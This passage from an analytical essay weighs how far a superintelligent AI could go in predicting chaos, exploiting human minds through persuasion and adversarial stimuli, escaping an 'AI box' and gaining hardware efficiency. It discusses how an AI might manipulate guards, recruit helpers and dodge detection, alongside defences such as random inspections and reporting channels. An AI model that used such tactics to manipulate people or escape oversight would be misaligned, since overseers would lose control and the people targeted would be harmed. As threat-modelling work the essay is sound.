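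Some physicists would rule out even less, because they doubt that the laws for particles fully determine what large systems do. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) argues that those laws aren't exact enough to govern everything that happens. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) replies that many phenomena once seemed unconnected to known laws, as rainbows did until people understood how water refracts light.

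### Faster-than-light travel and the empty sky

Yudkowsky's quiz show includes one feat that he thinks no superintelligence could perform, crossing astronomical distances much faster than light. He excludes wormholes whose far end has already been delivered at a slower speed. Relativity implies the same limit, but the sceptical contestant replies that current physics could be wrong, so Yudkowsky adds an argument from astronomical observations.

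If such travel were practical, a single expanding species could spread across the universe very quickly. Yet nobody has mined the asteroid belt, and astronomers don't see stars surrounded by solar panels, which would glow in infrared. Some species might hide or stay at home, but that would explain the lack of evidence only if nearly all of them did so.

The argument also relies on the Sun having formed early in the period when stars could support life. This makes sense if expanding civilisations will eventually occupy the later stars, preventing new life from evolving there. But if those civilisations could travel much faster than light, they would have occupied the stars sooner, and people should find themselves around a star that formed even earlier.

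Several readers replied that life may be rare. If no other civilisation has ever existed, the sky will look empty however fast anyone could travel. One answer was that people should then expect to live in an older universe, which would have had more time for such an unlikely event. But faster-than-light travel would make the expected date earlier, so combined with rare life it could produce the date people observe. Another reader pointed out that the Sun isn't early compared with other yellow stars, and is early only if red dwarfs, small stars that last far longer, can support complex life.

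The reasoning also depends on how people treat observer selection, which means that they can observe only times and places where observers exist. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be colonised, with one early civilisation that prevents any others, or open, with one early civilisation and nine later ones. If people reason as though they were a random civilisation in whichever universe exists, their chance of being early is 1 in the colonised universe and 1/10 in the open one. Learning that they are early then raises the probability of the colonised universe from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 91 per cent.

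A commenter prefers a rule that also favours universes with more civilisations, because people are more likely to exist in them. Under this rule, the open universe starts with ten times the weight, which cancels the effect of being early and leaves the probability at 50 per cent. The Sun's age then provides no evidence that anyone will colonise the later stars.

We see no signs of alien civilisations, which suggests that either faster-than-light travel isn't easy or expanding civilisations aren't common, but doesn't show which. The main reason to think faster-than-light travel is impossible is still relativity, which experiments have tested very precisely. The light-speed limit does little to protect people on Earth, though, since a signal travelling at that speed could reach the other side of the planet in about 0.07 seconds.

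### Chaos as a limit on prediction

Chaos limits what an AI could predict even if it knew all the laws. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ0, the error after time t is

δ(t) = δ0 × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at time

T = ln(Δ/δ0) / λ

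Because the forecast time grows with the logarithm of the precision, multiplying the precision by a given factor adds only a fixed amount of time. A measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits a round disk on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold, so λ is ln(5), or 1.6 per bounce. An observer who can locate the ball to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre can forecast its path for nearly eight bounces. An observer with a thousand times the precision could locate it to within the width of an atom, but would gain only ln(1000)/1.6, or about four more bounces. After twelve bounces, this observer's error is as large as the disks. No observer can do better, because a ball's position can't be measured more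 finely than the width of an atom.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even an AI with unlimited intelligence could not do some tasks well, because it would still have to obey physical laws. Weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead, for instance, are less accurate than historical averages. An AI could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, such as a region's typical rainfall. But Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which could make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely for long.

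AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence on chaos in brains. In one network of guinea pig neurons, errors double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of electrical activity during epileptic seizures, they double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold offsets about ten doublings, so it would extend a forecast of a seizure by only 3 to 5 seconds.

The evidence for healthy brains is less clear. Some studies find signs of chaos in ordinary brain activity, while others show that random noise could produce the same signs. People are still fairly predictable in many ways. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes 3 to 12 days of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of twenty people. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted behaviour, with bursts of chaotic activity when the behaviour changed. An AI might therefore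 know that a guard goes to lunch at noon even if it can't forecast the guard's brain activity a minute ahead.

### Steering without long-range prediction

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* concludes that chaos limits how skilled a player can be. One reader objected that this doesn't follow, because the calculation describes a table with no player. If a player could nudge the ball to within a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce, the error would grow to 5 millimetres by the next bounce. The player would then correct it, and so would only need to predict one bounce ahead, however long the game lasted.

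Engineers use feedback in the same way. Some chaotic systems can be stabilised without it. According to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) upright, although it normally swings chaotically. The post also objects that the argument from chaos would rule out human planning, yet humans live among the same chaotic systems and still make plans that work. Chaos would therefore limit an AI decisively only if people had already found nearly all the regularities in the world.

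Steering requires a controller that can measure and act faster than the errors grow. AI Impacts adds that the controller's signals must be able to correct whatever causes the errors. If brains amplify the random motion of atoms, complete control would require tiny corrections inside the skull, which nobody could make by talking. If those effects average out before they influence whole neurons, the important disturbances come from outside, and a controller might be able to supply them. Even then, a conversation would be too slow to control anything like a seizure, since an error would grow at least a thousandfold in a five-second pause between replies. But a persuader only has to influence a decision, such as whether to unlock a door, and many different patterns of brain activity could lead to the same decision.

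An AI that depends on correcting its plan as it goes also has to stay in contact with the people and machines it is trying to control, which creates more chances for it to be noticed. It could avoid this by choosing a plan that needs no corrections, but that plan would have to rely on things the AI could predict from the start. Defenders can make such a plan harder by leaving some choices to chance, such as which data centre to inspect next, as long as the AI can't see or influence the draw.

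## Exploits of human mental processes

Nobody can work out from physical laws whether mental exploits are possible, but psychologists have run experiments to measure how images, games and conversations change what people see, choose and believe. Most of the effects are small or harmless, though one television programme sent hundreds of children to hospital.

### Persuasion, manipulation and exploits

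Suppose an AI wants a night guard to open a locked door. It could tell the guard, truthfully, that somebody is trapped inside. This is persuasion by reasons, because the guard would still consider it a good reason after learning everything about the situation.

The AI could instead impersonate the guard's manager and demand that the guard hurry. This is manipulation through known biases, since people tend to obey authority and check less when they are rushed. It would work on some guards, but others would call the manager to check.

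A mental exploit would be something like a pattern on a screen, or an odd series of sentences, that would make nearly any guard open the door, whatever they thought of doing so.

The boundaries are blurred. A confidence trick that worked on 99 people in 100 would count as an exploit even if every step relied on a bias from a psychology textbook. A false claim falls between persuasion and manipulation, because it looks like a reason but the listener would reject it if they knew it was false.

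To cause a catastrophe, an exploit would have to work on most people, or at least on the people guarding something important. Its effect would have to be large and last long enough for the person to do something that helps the AI. It would have to reach people through ordinary channels such as text, speech or a screen. The AI would also need to discover it without long experiments on its targets, because they might notice. Researchers have found effects that meet one or two of these conditions, but none that comes close to meeting them all.

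### A cartoon that caused seizures

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* that included flashing light. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. Others had headaches, nausea or blurred vision, and estimates of the total affected run to several thousand.

The Pokémon episode is probably the clearest real case of an ordinary broadcast changing people's brain activity without giving them any reasons, but it affected a very small share of the audience. Rossen reports in *When Pokémon Sent Hundreds of Viewers to the Hospital* that the series drew roughly 4 million viewers a week. If about that many saw the episode, 685 seizures is about 1 for every 5,800 viewers.

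That is close to the usual estimate of how many people have photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights or certain patterns trigger seizures. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* gives a figure of 1 person in 4,000. Between 0.3 and 8 per cent of people show an abnormal brain response to flashing light, but many never have a seizure. Even a broadcast that affected everyone with such a response would therefore leave more than nine people in ten unaffected.

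In one survey, the affected children were more likely to have been concentrating on the programme, sitting close to the screen and watching in a dim room. Most of the children who had seizures had a personal or family history of them.

The cartoon's makers weren't trying to hurt anyone, so a deliberate search might find something worse. But people responded quickly. Japan and Britain developed broadcasting guidelines, and *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that fewer seizures in Japan were attributed to television afterwards. An attacker who used an exploit on the public might have only one good chance before people learned to block it. Defences can fall behind, however. Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026), in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society*, point out that short videos, virtual-reality headsets and illuminated buildings now produce stimuli that the writers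 of broadcasting codes didn't foresee.

Other visual effects last longer and affect far more people, but are of no use to an attacker. The best known is the McCollough effect, which the psychologist Celeste McCollough described in 1965. After people look at certain coloured stripes for a few minutes, black-and-white stripes seem faintly tinted to them. The tint can last for days, and in some experiments has lasted for months. A brief visual input can evidently cause a lasting change in how people see, but seeing a faint tint is far from being made to open a locked door.

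### Designing stimuli on a model of the brain

Some experiments test whether an attacker could design an input on a computer and then use it on people the attacker had never studied. They start from adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make an image-recognition program mistake one thing for another. Making one usually requires seeing how each small change to the picture affects the program's answer. Nobody can inspect a human brain that way, but an image that fools several programs often fools another the attacker has never examined.

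In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people on pictures altered to fool ten image-recognition networks at once. The researchers had added a stage to each network that imitated the blurring of the human eye. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and pressed one of two buttons to say, for example, whether it showed a cat or a dog. They made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the originals. In most comparisons they also made more mistakes than when the researchers added the same alteration upside down, so the alterations did more than make the pictures less clear.

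In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see a picture of an aeroplane, altered to look more like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, they picked the answer that the alteration favoured.

MIT Technology Review's *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* (2018) described the results under a headline that overstates them. The alterations were large enough to see, and people who had unlimited time generally weren't fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Slower processing in the brain may protect people from such images, or people may be just as vulnerable, but to images that researchers can't find with these networks because the networks aren't similar enough to the brain.

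Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit on viewing. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants chose which of two versions of the same picture looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the picture showed something else. They chose the version altered towards the named object about 53 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the alterations had no effect.

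This is good evidence that the alterations affect perception, but the task was designed to detect very weak effects. Participants had to choose a picture even if they thought neither looked like a cat, so the result doesn't mean that 5 per cent of people mistook an omelette for a cat.

Other research found less agreement between people and machines. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, and it fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for this. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler alterations and compared versions of the same picture, so their results are harder to explain as such guesses.

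Better models of human vision seem to produce stronger effects. In 2023 Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo designed small image alterations using networks trained to resist adversarial images. Such networks tend to process images more as people do. The alterations often made people report a category that the researchers had chosen in advance. This result weakens any argument that the effects must stay small because early experiments found small ones.

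Researchers have also used models to find stimuli that produce particular brain activity. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded from electrodes in the visual cortex of monkeys and used an artificial neural network to design images for particular recording sites. The images typically raised activity at those sites about 40 per cent above their strongest response to natural pictures. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) scanned five people reading 1,000 sentences, fitted a model to the results, and used it to choose new sentences predicted to raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The new sentences had the intended effects on people the researchers hadn't scanned before.

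These experiments come closest to the last condition. In the language study, the stimuli worked on people whose brains had not been used to design them, and in the monkeys, the stimuli were designed with a model instead of by trial and error. But an effect on brain activity is far from an effect on behaviour. The sentences that most excited the language areas tended to be surprising, and a person can find a sentence surprising without acting on it.

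### Steering choices in a game

In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan went further and tried to control what people did. They first trained a network to imitate how people played some simple games. They then trained a second program to influence the imitation, and finally used the second program on real players.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward. A program controlled when each option would pay, with the hidden aim of getting players to choose one of them more often. It had to offer the same number of rewards on both, so it could steer people only through the timing. Players chose the target option about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected without steering.

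Over the whole game, the players had no reason to favour either option, so this is fairly pure manipulation. It also shows how an AI might practise on a simulated person before it approaches a real one. But the program controlled every reward in a two-button game, and nothing outside the game gave players a reason to resist. Even 70 per cent isn't very reliable if an attacker needs several choices to go its way, since the chance of five independent successes is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent.

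### How persuasive AI is now

Much larger studies have measured ordinary conversations. Two of the main ones are by a group that includes researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average, and telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. The researchers estimate that combining the best model, training and instructions would shift opinion by about 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who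 disagreed at first.

Two of the findings count somewhat against the idea that each person's mind has a hidden weakness to exploit. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points and never more than 1. Telling the model to use psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling it to simply supply information. However, the model had little personal data, and an AI that had read ten years of someone's private messages might do better.

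Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. At that rate, another 20 points would take around four trillion times as much computation. An extrapolation that far beyond the data is unreliable, and it wouldn't predict the discovery of a new kind of influence. It does suggest that such a discovery would have to come from something other than making today's models bigger. Differences in later training mattered more, with two versions of GPT-4o differing by 3.5 points.

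Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

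| Human persuaders | How many | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while the other leads combine several. None of the individual estimates for debaters or online workers exceeded the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

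The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from writing quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

The most effective AI persuasion measured so far works by giving people many apparent reasons. Whether this is persuasion by reasons depends on whether the claims are true, and participants were bad at judging this. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel lied to. An AI could therefore mislead people on a large scale without a mental exploit.

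A fourth experiment tested whether people could be persuaded to donate money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

The effects faded over time. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

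The effect wouldn't need to last to sway a one-off decision, such as opening a door. But these experiments measured opinions that people could revise without consequence, and gifts of less than a pound. The participants were paid volunteers with no particular reason to be wary, and nobody has comparable data on system administrators who know that an AI may try to persuade them to let it through. The persuaders were also models from 2025 and 2026, so the results can't show what a superintelligence could do.

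### Delusions associated with chatbots

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who became deluded, or whose delusions grew worse, during long conversations with chatbots. Joseph Pierre and colleagues published one of the more detailed cases. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which had told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been taking prescribed stimulants and had gone without sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

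Case reports can show that something happens and suggest how. Chatbots often agree with their users and are available at any hour, so they could plausibly feed a belief that a friend would have questioned. But a single case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and a collection of cases can't show how common the problem is, because nobody reports uneventful conversations.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. This figure doesn't measure harm caused by the chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3 per cent of people, so one would expect many users to show such signs even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI's estimate could also be too low, since the company could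 count only people whose messages gave some indication of their condition.

A better test would compare the rate of new psychosis cases among chatbot users with the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots. About 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, or about 200,000 among 800 million users. If chatbots raised that rate by a tenth, they would cause 20,000 extra cases a year. This would be a serious harm and would easily account for the published reports, but it would affect only 1 in 40,000 users each year.

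These cases show that text on a screen may contribute to severe and lasting changes in a few people. They don't show that anyone can cause such changes in a chosen person. The published cases usually involve long conversations and often other risk factors, and the resulting beliefs seem to depend heavily on what the person already hoped or feared. These limits might not hinder an AI looking for a few devoted helpers among hundreds of millions of users, but they would hinder one that had to get past a particular guard.

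### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing a claim he often heard, that people could stay safe from a dangerous AI by cutting it off from the outside world and refusing to release it. He played the AI in a text conversation with a gatekeeper, played by someone who doubted that any AI could persuade them to release it.

The conversation lasted at least two hours, and the gatekeeper had to take part throughout. The AI player couldn't offer money or other real-world rewards, and couldn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into releasing it accidentally. The gatekeeper could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, even after losing every argument. Afterwards the players announced only the result.

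Yudkowsky reported winning the first two games. He then played three more for larger stakes, won one and lost two, and stopped. Another player, who posted as Tuxedage, reported losing a game and later winning two.

Three wins in five games is surprising if one expected the gatekeeper always to win, but five games are too few to show how often the method works. An AI player with a true success rate of 25 per cent would win at least three games in five about one time in ten, and one with a rate of 90 per cent would win three or fewer about one time in twelve. The gatekeepers also weren't a random sample. They had volunteered for a long argument about AI, and people who enjoy such arguments may be unusually willing to follow one to an odd conclusion.

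Many people object that nobody has released a transcript. One reader complained that, for all outsiders could tell, Yudkowsky might have bribed his opponents to lose. The same reader thought it unfair to mention the experiment alongside attacks such as Rowhammer, because Rowhammer's discoverers had demonstrated it. There is no particular reason to suspect a bribe, and the losing gatekeepers confirmed the results. But without a transcript, outsiders can't check what persuaded them. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have let the AI win so that people would take the danger more seriously, which would not be a reason to release a real AI.

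A defender could answer, probably correctly, that a transcript would be misleading because an argument that worked on one person may look weak to everyone else. But this also makes the experiment worse evidence for a mental exploit, which has to work reliably on different people.

If the reports are accurate, a person can sometimes talk another person into a decision they had firmly expected not to make. Gatekeepers can also succeed in refusing, as two did against Yudkowsky. Companies now connect their AIs to the internet, and people give them the passwords to their accounts. Several readers thought this made the question less important, because an AI that already has access doesn't need to persuade anyone to let it out.

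### The brain as an unsecured system

Yudkowsky ends his quiz show by asking what a superintelligence could do to a human mind by talking to it. The sceptical contestant says that people are stubborn and can always refuse. His opponent replies that he is picturing an AI that tries to win an argument, but it might act more like a security researcher, treating the brain as a machine and searching for inputs that produce a particular result.

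Yudkowsky suggests that a secure brain might never accept an invalid argument, or never enter a state in which it harms itself or others. People's mistakes might also be random, so that no bad idea spread from one person to the next. Human brains meet none of these conditions. He also thinks stubbornness can be a weakness, because an AI could lead a stubborn person to conclude that they were immune to its influence, and they would then keep talking to it without taking precautions.

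He seems right that brains are insecure by the standards of computer security, but it doesn't follow that anyone can control them precisely. A person who hits a computer with a hammer has broken its security, but can't make it transfer money to a chosen account that way. Similarly, it may be much easier to confuse or upset a guard than to make them open a door. Arbital's argument that psychology is a strongly uncontainable domain supports the claim that surprising influences exist, but not that they give any particular degree of control.

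People also differ, whereas an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular program can use it on millions of identical copies. Brains develop under different genes and experiences, and the results with flashing lights and adversarial images show how much responses vary. A weakness in a basic process that everyone shares, such as early vision, might be more uniform. But known effects of that kind, such as the McCollough effect, are far from controlling what a person decides.

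A brain also changes from moment to moment. The same sentence may affect someone differently when they are tired or have just argued with their partner. An attacker can correct for some of this, and for noise and chaos in the brain, by watching the person's reactions. But that works better for nudging someone towards a decision over several weeks than for producing an exact state of mind with a single message.

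The attacking AI gets few chances to practise, because it can't restart a guard as it could a computer, and the guard will remember a strange conversation and may tell a colleague. This objection is strong if the AI has to learn everything from its target, but weaker if it can learn from other people. It might train a simulation on human behaviour, as Dezfouli and his colleagues did, or experiment on the millions who already talk to it every day.

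Some writers think that social media companies could already have found powerful exploits by trying countless arrangements of posts and recording how users react, but one large published test doesn't support this. Facebook changed the emotional content that 689,003 users saw for a week in 2012. Users who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words, by about 0.1 percentage points. A company might keep a stronger result secret, and a week of filtered posts is a crude experiment compared with what a superintelligence could design. Still, a huge sample mainly helps researchers detect very small effects, and doesn't guarantee that they will find a large one.

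Other people provide a further defence. Someone who has fallen for a fraud often can't see it, while their daughter or their bank can. An AI that took over a guard's judgement completely would still have to deal with any colleague who noticed the open door. It could try to isolate its target, or keep the target's behaviour looking normal, but both would make the attack harder. This defence is weaker if everyone nearby relies on the same AI for advice.

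### One per cent of people, or five particular people

Whether an unreliable method is dangerous depends on how many people the attacker needs and whether it matters who they are. Suppose a message works on 1 per cent of people. An AI that sends it to a million people will influence about 10,000 of them. But if the AI needs five particular people, and the message works on each independently, the chance of getting all five is

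0.01^5 = 10^(−10)

or 1 in 10 billion. For an even chance of getting all five, the method would have to work on each person about 87 per cent of the time. Nothing in the experiments on persuasion or perception suggests that anybody can influence an important decision that reliably.

An AI would try to avoid needing five particular people. If any one of the five would do, the same message has a 4.9 per cent chance of success. If it doesn't matter who helps, the AI can start with the 10,000 people it has already influenced. If one person in 1,000 has access to something dangerous, such as a pathogen laboratory or a power company's control system, that group would include about ten of them.

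The calculation also assumes that the AI's chances of success with each person are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance the AI has found a weakness everyone shares, and that otherwise its message works on nobody. It would then have a 1 per cent chance of getting all five, which is 100 million times higher than if the chances were independent. Colleagues may also share weaknesses because they have the same training, trust the same manager or have read the same forged report. An organisation can make their judgements more independent by having them check a request separately and through different channels.

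Failed attempts matter as well. An AI that tried one person after another, with a 1 per cent chance of success each time, would eventually succeed if nobody ever noticed. But suppose each person who isn't influenced has a 10 per cent chance of reporting something odd, and a single report is enough to stop the attack. The chance of a success before the first report is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09

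or about 9 per cent. If only one failure in 1,000 led to a report, it would be about 91 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that defenders could gain a lot by recording conversations with AIs and making it easy for people to report strange ones, even if they had no idea what an exploit would look like.

An AI could achieve some goals through mass influence. A 1 per cent shift can decide a close election, and a few thousand loyal followers could give an AI money, workers and hiding places. Killing everyone by this means alone would be much harder. An exploit that reached all 8 billion people and worked on 99 per cent of them would leave 80 million unaffected. They might not stay free for long if everyone else had turned against them, so an exploit that powerful could still end human control. But it would have to be far stronger and more reliable than any effect researchers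 have measured. An AI could instead recruit a few thousand people through flattery, wages and false claims, but people have already foreseen that route.

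## Faster computing through hardware and its physical limits

Physicists can calculate how much computing the laws of nature allow, but nobody has a similar way to calculate the limits of mental exploits. Present computers fall short of the physical limits by a factor of thousands or more, so large gains are possible in principle. It is much less clear that an AI could achieve them quickly or in secret.

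### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. It is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing information produces heat. At the smallest scale, physical laws never turn two different states into the same state. Erasing sets a bit to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before, so the difference between the two cases has to survive somewhere else. It normally ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The mathematician John von Neumann had guessed that every logical step must produce this heat, but Landauer showed that only steps that lose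 information do. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, so no information is lost because the input can be worked out from the output. An AND gate loses information because it gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, and a 0 isn't enough to tell which of the three went in.

Since the minimum is proportional to temperature, a very cold computer might seem to avoid most of it. But a refrigerator needs energy to move heat from a cold place to a warm one. To remove an amount of heat Q from a computer at temperature Tc into a room at Th, even a perfect refrigerator uses Q(Th − Tc)/Tc. The total cost of erasing a bit is then

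kTc ln 2 × (1 + (Th − Tc)/Tc) = kTh ln 2

which is what it would have cost in the warm room. To save energy this way, the computer would have to be somewhere naturally cold, such as deep space.

### The quantum speed limit

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin found a separate limit on speed. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can perform at most

2E / (πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds.

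The appendix of *Spacetime foam* (2008), a physics paper, gives a short proof that a system's average energy E, measured from its ground state, limits how fast it can perform an operation. An operation has to move the system into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one it started in. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels En with weights pn, and after a time t the real part of its overlap with the starting state is the sum of pn cos(En t/ħ). For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). When the two states are fully distinguishable, the overlap is zero and the sine terms sum to zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so t must be at least πħ/(2E).

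Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer. It contains 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc^2, so it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates wouldn't raise this limit, because each gate would run proportionally slower.

This limit has no practical bearing on AI, because heat constrains chip designers long before it does. To reach it, a computer would have to use all the energy in its mass, about as much as a 21-megaton bomb releases. In a real computer, nearly all of that energy stays locked up in particles and does no computing, while billions of electrons represent a single bit. Even the energy a chip spends on logic would allow much faster switching than engineers achieve. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy for switching a logic gate at 10^−16 joules or more, and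 a transistor's switching time at about 10^−10 seconds. With that much energy, the Margolus–Levitin bound would allow a switch in 1.7 × 10^−18 seconds, about 60 million times faster.

### How far a current chip is from Landauer's limit

According to NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, its Rubin processor performs 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of them. That is 2,500 watts for each processor, including its share of the site's other equipment. One operation therefore uses

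2,500 / (3.5 × 10^16) ≈ 7.1 × 10^−14 joules

Comparing this with Landauer's limit requires an assumption about how many bits an operation erases. An operation that takes in two 4-bit numbers, discards them and keeps a 4-bit answer must erase at least 4 bits. Real circuits also erase many intermediate results. Ho and his co-authors estimate that an efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation. Counting each switch as one erased bit is rough but reasonable.

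| Bits erased per operation | Landauer cost at 300 K (joules) | Rubin's energy use as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 × 10^−20 | 6.2 million |
| 30 | 8.6 × 10^−20 | 830,000 |
| 300 | 8.6 × 10^−19 | 83,000 |
| 3,000 | 8.6 × 10^−18 | 8,300 |

The assumption changes the answer by a factor of 750. The gap is large in every row, but part of it would be very hard to close. Heat in the chip can flip a bit protected by an energy of only kT ln 2, and Ho and colleagues think reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times that energy. With 300 erased bits, that would reduce the usable gap from 83,000 to between 830 and 8,300.

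### What conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how much more efficient chips could become without abandoning the present technology, known as CMOS. They added two costs, the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V^2

Here Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of switches (and of wires charged), C is the wire capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. They chose a plausible range for each quantity, drew many random combinations of values and looked at the spread of results.

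Wires are the harder problem because their capacitance per metre has stayed about the same since at least 2007, even as transistors shrank. The energy needed to charge a wire depends on the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut it 49-fold. But at very low voltages, a transistor's current differs little between on and off, and the leaking current wastes the energy saved.

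Ho and colleagues' middle estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip at the time. Their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. The same middle estimate would be about 340 times Rubin's efficiency, but the Rubin figure counts power for the whole site and the H100 figure counts only the chip, so the larger multiple doesn't mean that the room for improvement has grown.

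Forethought's later *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* similarly suggests that chip technology could add a factor of about 100 within the current approach, and about a million in total if engineers came close to Landauer's limit. The larger figure would need a different kind of chip, since Ho and colleagues excluded optical and analogue devices, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute inside the memory.

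Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, even the 200-fold gain would take nearly 16 years, since 1.4^16 is about 218. AI researchers might shorten that considerably, especially if they were themselves AIs, though they would still have to make and test each generation of chips.

Greater efficiency also doesn't make computing cheaper in proportion. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. If the chip had needed no electricity, its owner would have saved about 9 per cent of the combined cost. Efficiency matters more where the owner can't get enough power to run all the chips.

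### Reversible computing

A computer that never erased information could in principle escape Landauer's limit. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that any computation can be done this way. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, then runs its steps backwards to return the working memory to its starting state. It needs gates whose outputs determine their inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, the gate sets it to the AND of the first two without losing information.

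The chip must also avoid wasting energy when its voltages change. An ordinary chip charges a wire abruptly and then throws the stored energy away as heat. An adiabatic chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually, and returns most of the energy to the power supply. If the wire and its switch have resistance R and total capacitance C, and the change takes a time t much longer than RC, the heat is roughly

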